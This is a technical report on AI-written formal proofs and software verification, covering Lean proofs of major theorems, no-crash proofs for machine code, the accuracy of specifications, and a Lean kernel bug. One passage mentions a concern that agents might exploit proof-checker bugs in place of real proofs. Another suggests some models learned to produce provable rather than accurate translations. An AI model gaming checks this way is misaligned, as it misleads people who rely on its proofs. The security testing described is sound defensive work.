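The checks also show how different building a proof is from checking it. A build runs every tactic, but a checker needs only the resulting proof terms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, exported them to a 61.6-gigabyte file that anyone can download:

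| Task | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Build from source | 21 hours | large cloud machine |
| Check the exported terms with nanoda | 28 minutes | 80 threads |
| Check the exported terms with con-leche | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory |

The build time comes from a Chinese news report, Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the build and spend a few minutes on the check.

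The fastest checker, con-leche, was only a few months old. Its creator, Joachim Breitner, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Breitner's first design justified every step of every proof in set theory, which made it too slow. Instead, con-leche comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent.

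Checking can still take most of the resources when a proof consists mostly of calculation. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean project that verified the Riemann hypothesis only for nontrivial zeros with imaginary part up to 10⁸. It took 240 million lines and more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer, around 400 times the processor time needed to build the Fermat proof. A week later, Alpöge's proof covered all nontrivial zeros and used a fourteenth as many lines.

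### From 17.5 million lines to 113,000

Volunteers immediately tried to shorten the Riemann proof. They first deleted lemmas that the final theorem didn't depend on, but Jay reports that this removed at most 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. A proof can be much longer than necessary even if it uses every lemma. By November 26, further community work had cut the total by about a fifth.

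Rewriting worked far better. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions they had written with Claude. The readable one has about 478,000 lines, including a lot of explanation. The compact one has about 113,000 lines, of which 76,000 are code, so it is roughly 155 times shorter than the original. With Mathlib already compiled, it builds in one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, which many people could have at home.

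This took five days, so the length of a machine-written proof is weak evidence of how long the proof needs to be. Line counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. Judged by line count, the original Riemann proof would look harder than Fermat's Last Theorem, and the compact version would look easier than many textbooks.

The proof may get harder to shorten. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, found that volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable version by November 27, but it was still about 480,000 lines long. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter proof, thinks the next big reduction needs a new mathematical idea. But two days is a short time to judge by, and the compact version shows that much shorter code was already possible.

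Short code does not necessarily explain a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright.

### Maintaining and reusing the Fermat proof

The Fermat proof has plenty of obvious waste. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof, and Claude counted the repetitions. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. About a fifth of all the lines in those files are exact copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition occurs because agents prove each card in isolation and often rewrite the same helper lemmas.

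Upgrading the proof also takes a lot of work. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. Doing this by hand would have taken people a very long time. Claude's assessment already includes the upgrade, so the repairs took two weeks at most. The theorem stays proved without an upgrade, since the old version of Lean still accepts the old files, but anyone who wants to combine the proof with new mathematics will have to make such repairs repeatedly.

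Buzzard considers the proof strong evidence that people can build on machine-written mathematics, because its later parts use thousands of earlier results by the same agents. Using those results elsewhere is harder. Mathlib's maintainers want general theorems, but the agents proved restricted ones. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit, and Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand any AI-written code they submit, and more than 2,600 proposed changes are already waiting. Claude suggests that people use the files as a reference when they write general versions of the missing theory, such as modular curves and Hecke algebras.

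Lean Pool collects formalizations that don't fit Mathlib and keeps them working with Mathlib's latest version. Its requirements are less demanding than Mathlib's, and it uses automatic checks and language models in place of human reviewers. Its 129 projects total about 900,000 lines, so the Fermat proof is roughly fifteen times as large as the entire collection.

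## Proofs about the machine code of 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem reported that Claude had proved 239 theorems about 123 open-source libraries. The Fermat agents had worked from a published proof, but nobody had written proofs for Claude to follow here. Each theorem guarantees that a small test program built from a library won't crash on any input under 64 MB. This guarantee is modest compared with the seL4 kernel's, but the same one makes sense for almost any library.

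### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test feeds random data to a library to see whether anything breaks. Here is a simplified one for cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
  cJSON_Delete(json);
  return 0;
}
```

A program called a fuzzer runs this function repeatedly with different data. The test checks only for crashes and similar failures, so its developer doesn't have to supply right answers or describe what the library is supposed to do. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously for open-source software. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories, about eight times as many as the 123 libraries here.

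Fuzzing is bad at finding rare bugs. A bug that appears only when the input starts with four particular bytes would take about 4.3 billion random tries to find, on average. Real fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and make small changes to them. Theorem worked on this problem in 2025 with a testing method in which the computation needed grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. But the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing cannot cover them all.

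The project turned each fuzz test into a theorem of this form:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program runs on that input and exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the developer put in the code). A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Including these errors matters because many of them don't cause a crash. For example, the Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers read private data from servers that used OpenSSL, a cryptography library, while the servers kept running.

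Software converted the fuzz tests into theorems automatically. For this kind of theorem, writing the specification, the first of the five costs, therefore takes almost no extra work. People had already done most of that work when they wrote the tests.

### Proving that machine code cannot crash

A compiler turned each test program, together with the library code it uses, into instructions for a RISC-V processor. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq about those instructions.

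This needs a mathematical model of the processor. The model describes a state, which consists of the contents of the memory and of the registers (the processor's few dozen fast storage slots), and it has a rule for how each instruction changes the state. Here is a loop that adds up the bytes of an input:

```asm
loop: beq  a0, a1, done   # stop if the current address is the end
      lbu  t0, 0(a0)      # load the byte at the current address
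      add  t1, t1, t0     # add it to the total
      addi a0, a0, 1      # move on by one byte
      j    loop           # repeat
```

Register `a0` holds the current address, and `a1` holds the address just after the last byte. The only instruction that can go wrong is `lbu`, which reads memory. A proof that it never does could go like this:

1. At the start, `a0` is the address of the first byte, so it is at most `a1`.
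2. If the program reaches `lbu`, the two addresses are different, because otherwise `beq` would have left the loop. So `a0` is less than `a1`, and the byte belongs to the input.
3. Then `addi` adds one to `a0`, which is therefore still at most `a1`.
4. The distance between the two addresses shrinks by one each time, so the loop ends.

By induction, this covers inputs of every length. The condition that `a0` is at most `a1` is an invariant, like those in the seL4 kernel's proof. The invariant is obvious here, but a parser can have hundreds of loops and data structures that need their own invariants.

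A failed proof can also reveal a bug. Suppose the programmer had put the test at the end of the loop instead of the beginning. Step 2 would then fail, because the program would reach `lbu` without first checking that the addresses are different. When the input is empty, they are the same, so the program would read a byte beyond the input, move past the end address and continue through memory until something stopped it. Proving the theorem requires considering the empty input, which a developer can easily forget.

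When Claude found a bug like this, it patched the program and then proved the theorem about the patched version. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These fixes may be the project's most immediately useful result, although they protect users only once installed.

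The project needed a model of Linux as well as the processor, because programs rely on the operating system for things such as reading files and getting more memory. Mistakes in such a model can be subtle. For example, a request for memory can fail on Linux, and a program that doesn't check for the failure may crash. If the model assumed that these requests always succeed, someone could prove that this program never crashes.

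A proof about machine code has a big advantage over a proof about a description of the program, because it applies to the code that people run. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. The model produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks). The bugs were real, but the model could have made a mistake when it wrote the Lean version, so a proof about that version might not apply to the original code.

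### The limits of the guarantee

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | every input under 64 MB | larger inputs |
| Code | whatever the 239 test programs can reach | library functions that the tests never use |
| Failures | crashes, memory-safety errors, failed assertions | wrong answers |
| Running conditions | one thread, with all library code inside the program | several threads, or libraries loaded while the program runs |
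| Machine | the modelled RISC-V processor and Linux | faulty hardware, other processors |

The size limit can exclude real bugs. Suppose a program counts the bytes of its input in an ordinary C integer, which usually can't go above about 2.1 billion. The counter overflows on a 3 GB file but not on any input under 64 MB. For most parsers, 64 MB is a reasonable limit, since few people open JSON files that large, and a server can reject anything larger.

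The choice of processor matters more, because few computers in use today have a RISC-V chip. Most bugs in the C code would affect every processor, but some wouldn't. In C, the type `char` holds a single byte. On RISC-V Linux it normally runs from 0 to 255, while on x86 Linux it runs from −128 to 127. If a program uses a `char` as a position in a table of 256 entries, the byte 200 gives position 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it gives position −56, which is outside the table. So the theorem could be true of the RISC-V program and false of the x86 program compiled from the same C code.

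Leip announced a proof about x86 code a week after the Anthropic project. It covers a 64-bit program from start to finish as it runs on Linux, including the parts it uses from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It covers one program rather than 239, but the model of the x86 instructions can be reused for other programs.

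### 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C

The accepted proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or an average of 750,000 for each of the 239 test programs. Keles writes that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project. If that number includes discarded work, Claude wrote between five and six lines for every line in the final proofs, whereas the models in lf-lean wrote about 33.

Claude's proof for the cJSON example has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. The seL4 kernel needed about 27, for a much stronger theorem. Comparing the two proofs' efficiency by this ratio is misleading for several reasons.

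Only about a tenth of the proof concerns cJSON itself. The theorem covers a whole running program, which includes code that the cJSON developers didn't write. Even our five-line fuzz test needs functions that allocate and free memory, and these have to be correct for the program to be safe. The part about cJSON has about 160 lines of proof per line of C.

One line of C also becomes several machine instructions, as in the loop above, and the proof must cover each one. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. This is close to the ratios for the seL4 kernel and lf-lean, although the three ratios measure different things.

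Claude wrote tools that generated more than half of these lines. This makes sense for machine code, because much of the proof consists of routine facts, such as that `addi` changes only one register. A small program can produce thousands of such facts.

Rocq takes hours to check each proof. The proofs are separate, so 239 computers could check them all at once. A team could easily run these checks before every release, but they would be too slow for developers who change their code many times a day and expect test results within minutes.

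A machine-code proof also needs repairs more often than a proof about source code. If a new compiler version arranges the instructions differently, the old proof may fail even though the C code hasn't changed. The invariants usually stay the same, so I expect most of these repairs to be routine for a model, but Rocq still has to check the new proof.

### Proving more than the absence of crashes

A program can satisfy a no-crash theorem and still do the wrong thing. If cJSON read every 1.5 as 15, the proof would still hold. Such mistakes can seriously weaken security. In 2014, Apple fixed a bug in which a repeated line of code made its devices skip a check on the identity of websites. The software didn't crash, but an attacker could impersonate a bank's website.

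These mistakes are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automatic tools detect. They break often unwritten rules about how the software should behave. The researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. This method helps find logic bugs, but proving that there are none requires someone to state the rules.

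Some software already has rules written in ordinary language. Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. The standard describes how a compressed file begins, where the compressed data goes and how to calculate the checksum at the end. This result is much stronger than a no-crash theorem, and it goes further than the earlier zlib proof in Lean, which showed only that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The proof still depends on the formal version of the standard matching the English one, which a person has to judge.

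Python is harder because its behaviour is largely defined by CPython, the standard program for running it. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in the language Rust and used a verification tool called Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. But nobody can prove that the description is right without verifying CPython itself, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs in both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 mismatches all came from known edge cases.

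This combination of proof and testing seems like a sensible way to handle software that has no written standard. The proof covers every program in the chosen part of Python, and the tests can reveal mistakes in the description. But random programs are a limited test because they tend to use unusual combinations of features less often than people do on purpose.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind proved even stronger properties of machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals someone's current keys still can't read their old messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has broken into it. DeepMind's agents proved these properties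 for the unmodified library on 64-bit Arm processors, which are in most phones.

The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then found the proofs on their own. People therefore don't have to read 99.6% of the lines, but 26,000 is still a lot to review. The processor model can be reused for other Arm software. The definition of what makes Signal secure is useful mainly for Signal, whereas one sentence served as the specification for all 239 test programs.

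### How fast the cost is falling

Theorem estimates that the speed at which models can verify software doubles about every two months. METR's time horizons, the measure Theorem used in its lf-lean post, have doubled every six to seven months. So if the estimate is right, verification is improving about three times as fast as AI's general ability to do long software tasks.

The estimate is based on seven models released between May and September 2026. Those months are enough for only about two doublings, or a fourfold improvement. That is a very short period for measuring a trend, and a small error grows enormously when someone extends the line. The table shows what different improvements over these four months would imply by the end of 2027, if each trend continued:

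| Improvement from May to September 2026 | Doubling time | Further improvement by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 months | about 30 times |
| 4 times | 2 months | about 180 times |
| 6 times | 1½ months | about 830 times |

The first and last rows are hypothetical, but one unusually good or bad model among the seven could make a difference of this size. A comparison of two models, such as Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on 36 tasks, can't settle the matter either. It is useful for deciding which model to use but gives only one step of a trend.

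Speed also doesn't determine cost, since a model that finishes in half the time saves no money if it costs twice as much per hour. The number of tokens per proof is a better guide because users pay by the token, but the price per token also varies between models.

Costs can also fall without better models if work on one proof can be reused in others. Giving the agents a shared workspace saved only 17%, even though nine-tenths of the cJSON proof is about code outside cJSON, and other C programs need much of that code.

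One likely reason is that a proof's length is only loosely related to its cost. If Claude's tools generate most of the proof about common code, those lines cost little to produce, so reusing them saves little. Most of the cost would then come from finding each new library's invariants, which no other project can supply. The compiler can also produce different instructions for the same C function in two programs, in which case a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

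A 17% saving is still useful, but it is smaller than the improvement that Theorem's trend implies for a single month. If both figures are roughly right, better models will lower the cost of this kind of proof much more than reuse will.

### What it would cost to verify OpenSSL, or nearly everything

Theorem projects that verifying OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's servers use to encrypt their connections, would cost about $220,000. The library has roughly half a million lines of C, so if the price covers all of it, that's less than 50 cents per line. By Gernot Heiser's count on microkerneldude, the seL4 kernel took eleven person-years of proof for 7,500 lines. At a normal engineer's salary, that work would cost several times the projection for OpenSSL.

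The two prices are for very different guarantees. A no-crash proof would have ruled out Heartbleed if one of the test programs reached the faulty code. But it wouldn't rule out some of the most important failures in a cryptography library, such as mistakes that make OpenSSL accept a forged certificate or let an attacker work out a key from how long a calculation takes.

The projection also extends to a much larger program than those in the examples. OpenSSL is far larger than a program with 18,000 instructions, so the estimate depends on how the cost grows with size. I think it should grow roughly in proportion, because OpenSSL, unlike the seL4 kernel, contains many algorithms that don't depend on each other. OpenSSL also contains a lot of hand-written machine code. Proofs about compiled programs can handle that, as Leip points out, but the processor model has to include the special instructions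 that this code uses.

Theorem's larger projection is that by the end of 2027, 95% of the machine code in the Nix package collection could be verified for about $134 million. Nix is a system for building and installing software, and its collection has more than 100,000 packages. A government or a large technology company could pay $134 million without much difficulty, and a proof that most open-source software has no memory-safety errors would be worth far more.

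This projection is much less certain than the one for OpenSSL because it depends on how much models improve before the end of 2027, and the table above shows how widely that can vary. If costs follow the same trend as speed, a doubling time of three months instead of two would make the price about six times as high, or roughly $800 million, and a doubling time of a month and a half would lower it to about $30 million.

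Most of the packages also have no fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, so someone would have to write them. Language models can, but a bad test can make the theorem almost worthless. A test that calls only one of a package's two hundred functions will probably be easy to verify, and the package would then count as verified although the proof covered very little of it. Measuring the share of machine code that the proof covers, as Theorem does, is a good way to avoid this problem, because code that no test reaches doesn't count.

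The theorems about the 123 libraries don't cover programs that run several threads at once, as many large programs such as web browsers and databases do. Verifying most of the collection's machine code would require a model in which threads can interrupt each other between any two instructions. Proofs in such a model are harder because a fact about memory can stop being true when another thread runs. Prices from single-threaded programs are therefore probably too low for the multithreaded part of the collection.

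The remaining 5% could also matter more than its size suggests, because a flaw in one piece of code can compromise the code that runs with it. If the hardest 5% to verify includes the part of a browser that runs code from websites, attackers will target that part.

The $134 million would pay only for verifying the software as it stood on one day, and the proofs would need repair as the software changed. When the maintainers of Nix move to a new version of the compiler or the standard C library, they rebuild almost the entire collection, and a large part of the machine code changes. If repairing the proofs cost even a tenth of the original price, each of these updates would add more than $13 million, on top of the cost of keeping up with changes to the packages themselves. That would still be affordable, and better models should lower the cost.

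## When a checked proof does not establish what was wanted

The no-crash theorems about the 123 libraries share a one-sentence specification, which leaves little room for mistakes. Most specifications are much longer. If one is wrong, a proof assistant will still accept a valid proof that the code meets it. A proof can also cover only part of a system, and the kernel that checks it can have a bug. Cheaper proofs don't solve any of these problems, so symmetric scaling depends partly on what it costs to guard against them.

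### Statements that differ from the intended theorem

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard shows how easily someone could misstate Fermat's Last Theorem. The mistake looks roughly like this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this definition, but Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version has to assume that a, b and c are positive.

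This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, a deliberately wrong argument that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Kimina's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

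A failed proof can therefore reveal a statement that demands too much, but a successful proof can't reveal one that demands too little.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one people care about. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, which spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard counts 290 results that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture.

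Finding such gaps takes one comparison per paper, however long the proof is. A language model could make a first pass through all 290 papers for very little money, so I expect this kind of mistake to become rare once people routinely check for it.

A Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't establish that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but one estimate in OpenAI's written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching estimate in Lean needs five, so Lean hasn't confirmed the written version of that estimate.

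They also gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof helps someone who only wants the theorem, but not someone who wants to know whether the original argument works.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities in mathematical writing. I don't think this matters much in practice. No algorithm can succeed every time at finding proofs either, but language models now find a great many.

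### The definitions behind an enormous theorem

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers and powers, which Lean already defines. Other theorems require far more definitions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

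Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

No one can know what the agents proved without knowing how the code defines each family and each sporadic group. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions in an AI-written library. That is only one in every 7,700 lines of the project, but he has yet to meet anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

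Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that the agents proved the theorem. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had mistakenly described some other group, the Monster would be missing from the theorem's list. The theorem would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it.

But this argument only rules out lists that are too short. If one definition were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. So a reviewer mainly has to check that no definition is too broad, which should be quicker than checking that every definition is exactly right.

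A second set of definitions can also help catch mistakes. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, builds fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that Axiom's versions match these, any mistake in one set would have to appear in the other. Theorem used equivalence proofs for its textbook translation, and language models could probably write them here too. The Monster is not among the fifteen, so Axiom's definition of it would still need another check.

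The effort needed to read a mathematical statement depends on how many new definitions it needs, not on the length of its proof. The Fermat proof, for example, had a one-line goal. The Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines just to state, and nobody has a proof that could expose mistakes in those lines.

Libraries can spread the work of checking definitions over many theorems. Once experts have checked a definition in Mathlib, nobody needs to check it again for the next theorem. In November, Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, permanent tags link every declaration in the 16 million lines of Lean to the original text, so a mathematician can compare the two. People still have to do this, but they can share the results.

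Software benefits less from this because most programs introduce their own concepts. A specification is usually far shorter than its proof, which is the best reason to be optimistic that people can read it. But the specification can still grow as fast as the program, as the seL4 kernel's did.

### How well language models write specifications

If people don't have time to write all these specifications, language models will have to draft them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The models wrote specifications for the verification tool Verus.

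For example, a program may be supposed to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, but a model might write a specification that requires only that the number appear at the position returned. A program that returns position 3 when looking for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 could then pass verification, although the first 20 is at position 1 (counting from 0).

The researchers tested each specification on hidden examples of valid and invalid inputs and of right and wrong answers. Many of the examples came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. With a budget of $2.50 per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. The best open-weight model got 25.5% right.

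These models could often solve the problems they specified incorrectly. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are probably out of date, but the result suggests that a model can be good at programming without being equally good at writing specifications.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files in which models had written specifications and proofs. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks. In one example, a program had to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so a program given the lists [1, 2] and [3] could return [9].

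The 42.3% figure probably makes the specifications look worse than they are. One check uses Verus to try to prove that a specification is equivalent to a reference, and Verus can fail even when they are equivalent. Of the specifications this check flagged, 84.1% failed a test for whether they require no more than the reference does. A program that meets stricter requirements is no less safe, although some of these specifications may also omit something.

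The references had mistakes as well. The researchers picked out 61 of the 762 for review and found likely defects in 36. Restoring a missing guarantee in one reference made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed to match it. Human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark had similar problems.

Models are particularly bad at writing specifications when the program has a bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested them on incorrect C programs, and only about a quarter received a valid specification that matched the requirements. Some specifications would have let a verifier accept the faulty program, usually because the code had misled the model about what the program should do (82% of such cases for GPT-5.5). One precaution is to have the model write the specification from the requirements before it sees any code.

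| Study | What the models specified | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contest problems, in Verus | 78% for the best model, 51% to 58% for other frontier models |
| Wang and colleagues, VerusEval | Rust programs whose proofs Verus had accepted | 42% passed every check |
| *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* | C programs with bugs | about 25% |
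| Study cited by Tolmach and Klaus | Graduate-level mathematics, in Lean | 60.5%, though 89.5% compiled |

### Using models to attack specifications

A second model can review the specifications that the first one writes, but it will miss some mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 wrong ones (26%).

Suppose a reviewer that misses 26% of mistakes screened Gemini's specifications and rejected none of the correct ones. Out of every 100, it would approve 78 correct ones and about six wrong ones, so roughly 7% of the approved specifications would be wrong. A program with 200 separately specified functions would have about 14 wrong specifications, and one ten times as large would have about 140. To keep the number of wrong specifications from growing with program size, the models would have to make fewer mistakes per specification,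 or people would have to do more of the reviewing.

Missing requirements are especially hard to find by reading, because the reviewer sees only what the author wrote. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct, but the tests the models wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. It helped to throw out any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct.

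Specifications can be tested in the same way, by trying them on right and wrong answers. A specification that rejects a right answer is too strict, and one that accepts a wrong answer is too weak. When Agarwal and colleagues included tests with invalid inputs and wrong answers, the share of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications that seemed correct fell from 77% to 58%.

The method that caught Kimina's mistake does something similar for mathematics. It takes thousands of correct reasoning steps, changes each one to make it false, and has a model translate the result into Lean. A prover then tries to prove the translations. If it proves one, that translation is almost certainly wrong. Cornish and colleagues found that general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 turned false statements into provable ones much less often than small models trained for translation. The small models may have learned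 to produce provable statements rather than accurate ones.

AI should reduce the effort these attacks take at about the same rate as it does for proofs, since the work is similar and mostly automatic. But someone still has to decide which answers are wrong, and I expect that to remain the part that takes the most effort. Codeforces problems come with precise instructions, whereas the requirements for ordinary software are often vague or missing.

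Attempts at proof also expose mistakes nobody was looking for. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One affected an important step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof avoids it by taking a different route.

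Checked proofs about software can also fail to establish what was wanted. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from Python's standard interpreter into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. They have finished 16% of the interpreter so far. The project has produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

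### lean-zip: bugs outside the proof

Even a correct specification protects only the code it applies to. For example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib. Its theorem that decompressing compressed data restores the original covers all data smaller than one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a security researcher had Claude attack lean-zip.

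The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours and tried 48 handwritten files based on known weaknesses in other zlib software. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

It did find two serious bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. A ZIP file contains a number that gives the size of its compressed data. The program tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file, so a 156-byte file that listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash it.

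The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proof assumed was correct. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime allocated only 23 bytes and then let the program write past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

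Proving things about the archive code would be ordinary verification work. The effort required grows with the amount of unproved code, and AI reduces it as it does for other proofs. A simple tool could also list the functions that no theorem covers, which would have identified the archive code immediately.

Lean programs share one runtime, so people need to repair or verify it only once. A theorem about the final machine code, like those for the 123 libraries, would cover the runtime too, and this bug would have blocked the proof. But the proof would be much larger, as with cJSON.

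I think lean-zip is mostly a success for verification. The researcher's worst findings were in code the proof did not cover, and the proved code survived an unusually thorough attack. The proof has also made the library easier to improve. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, it compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds.

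A proof about an inaccurate model of the code can fail to apply to the real system at all. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, in a language called TLA+. Etcd uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude's model was essentially the one in the Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Nearly all such descriptions by frontier AI models had valid syntax, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real code. Running the model and the program on the same inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did, takes little effort and finds many of these differences.

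### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did an older version of the independent kernel nanoda, but the proof was wrong.

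de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the mistake. Lean lets users define data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. To handle these, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. Some parts of the original definition could disappear in this step, and the kernel then never checked them. By hiding an invalid expression there, someone could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows.

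Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks these expressions first. To trigger it, a file had to run code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers published a fix one hour after receiving a bug report on July 28.

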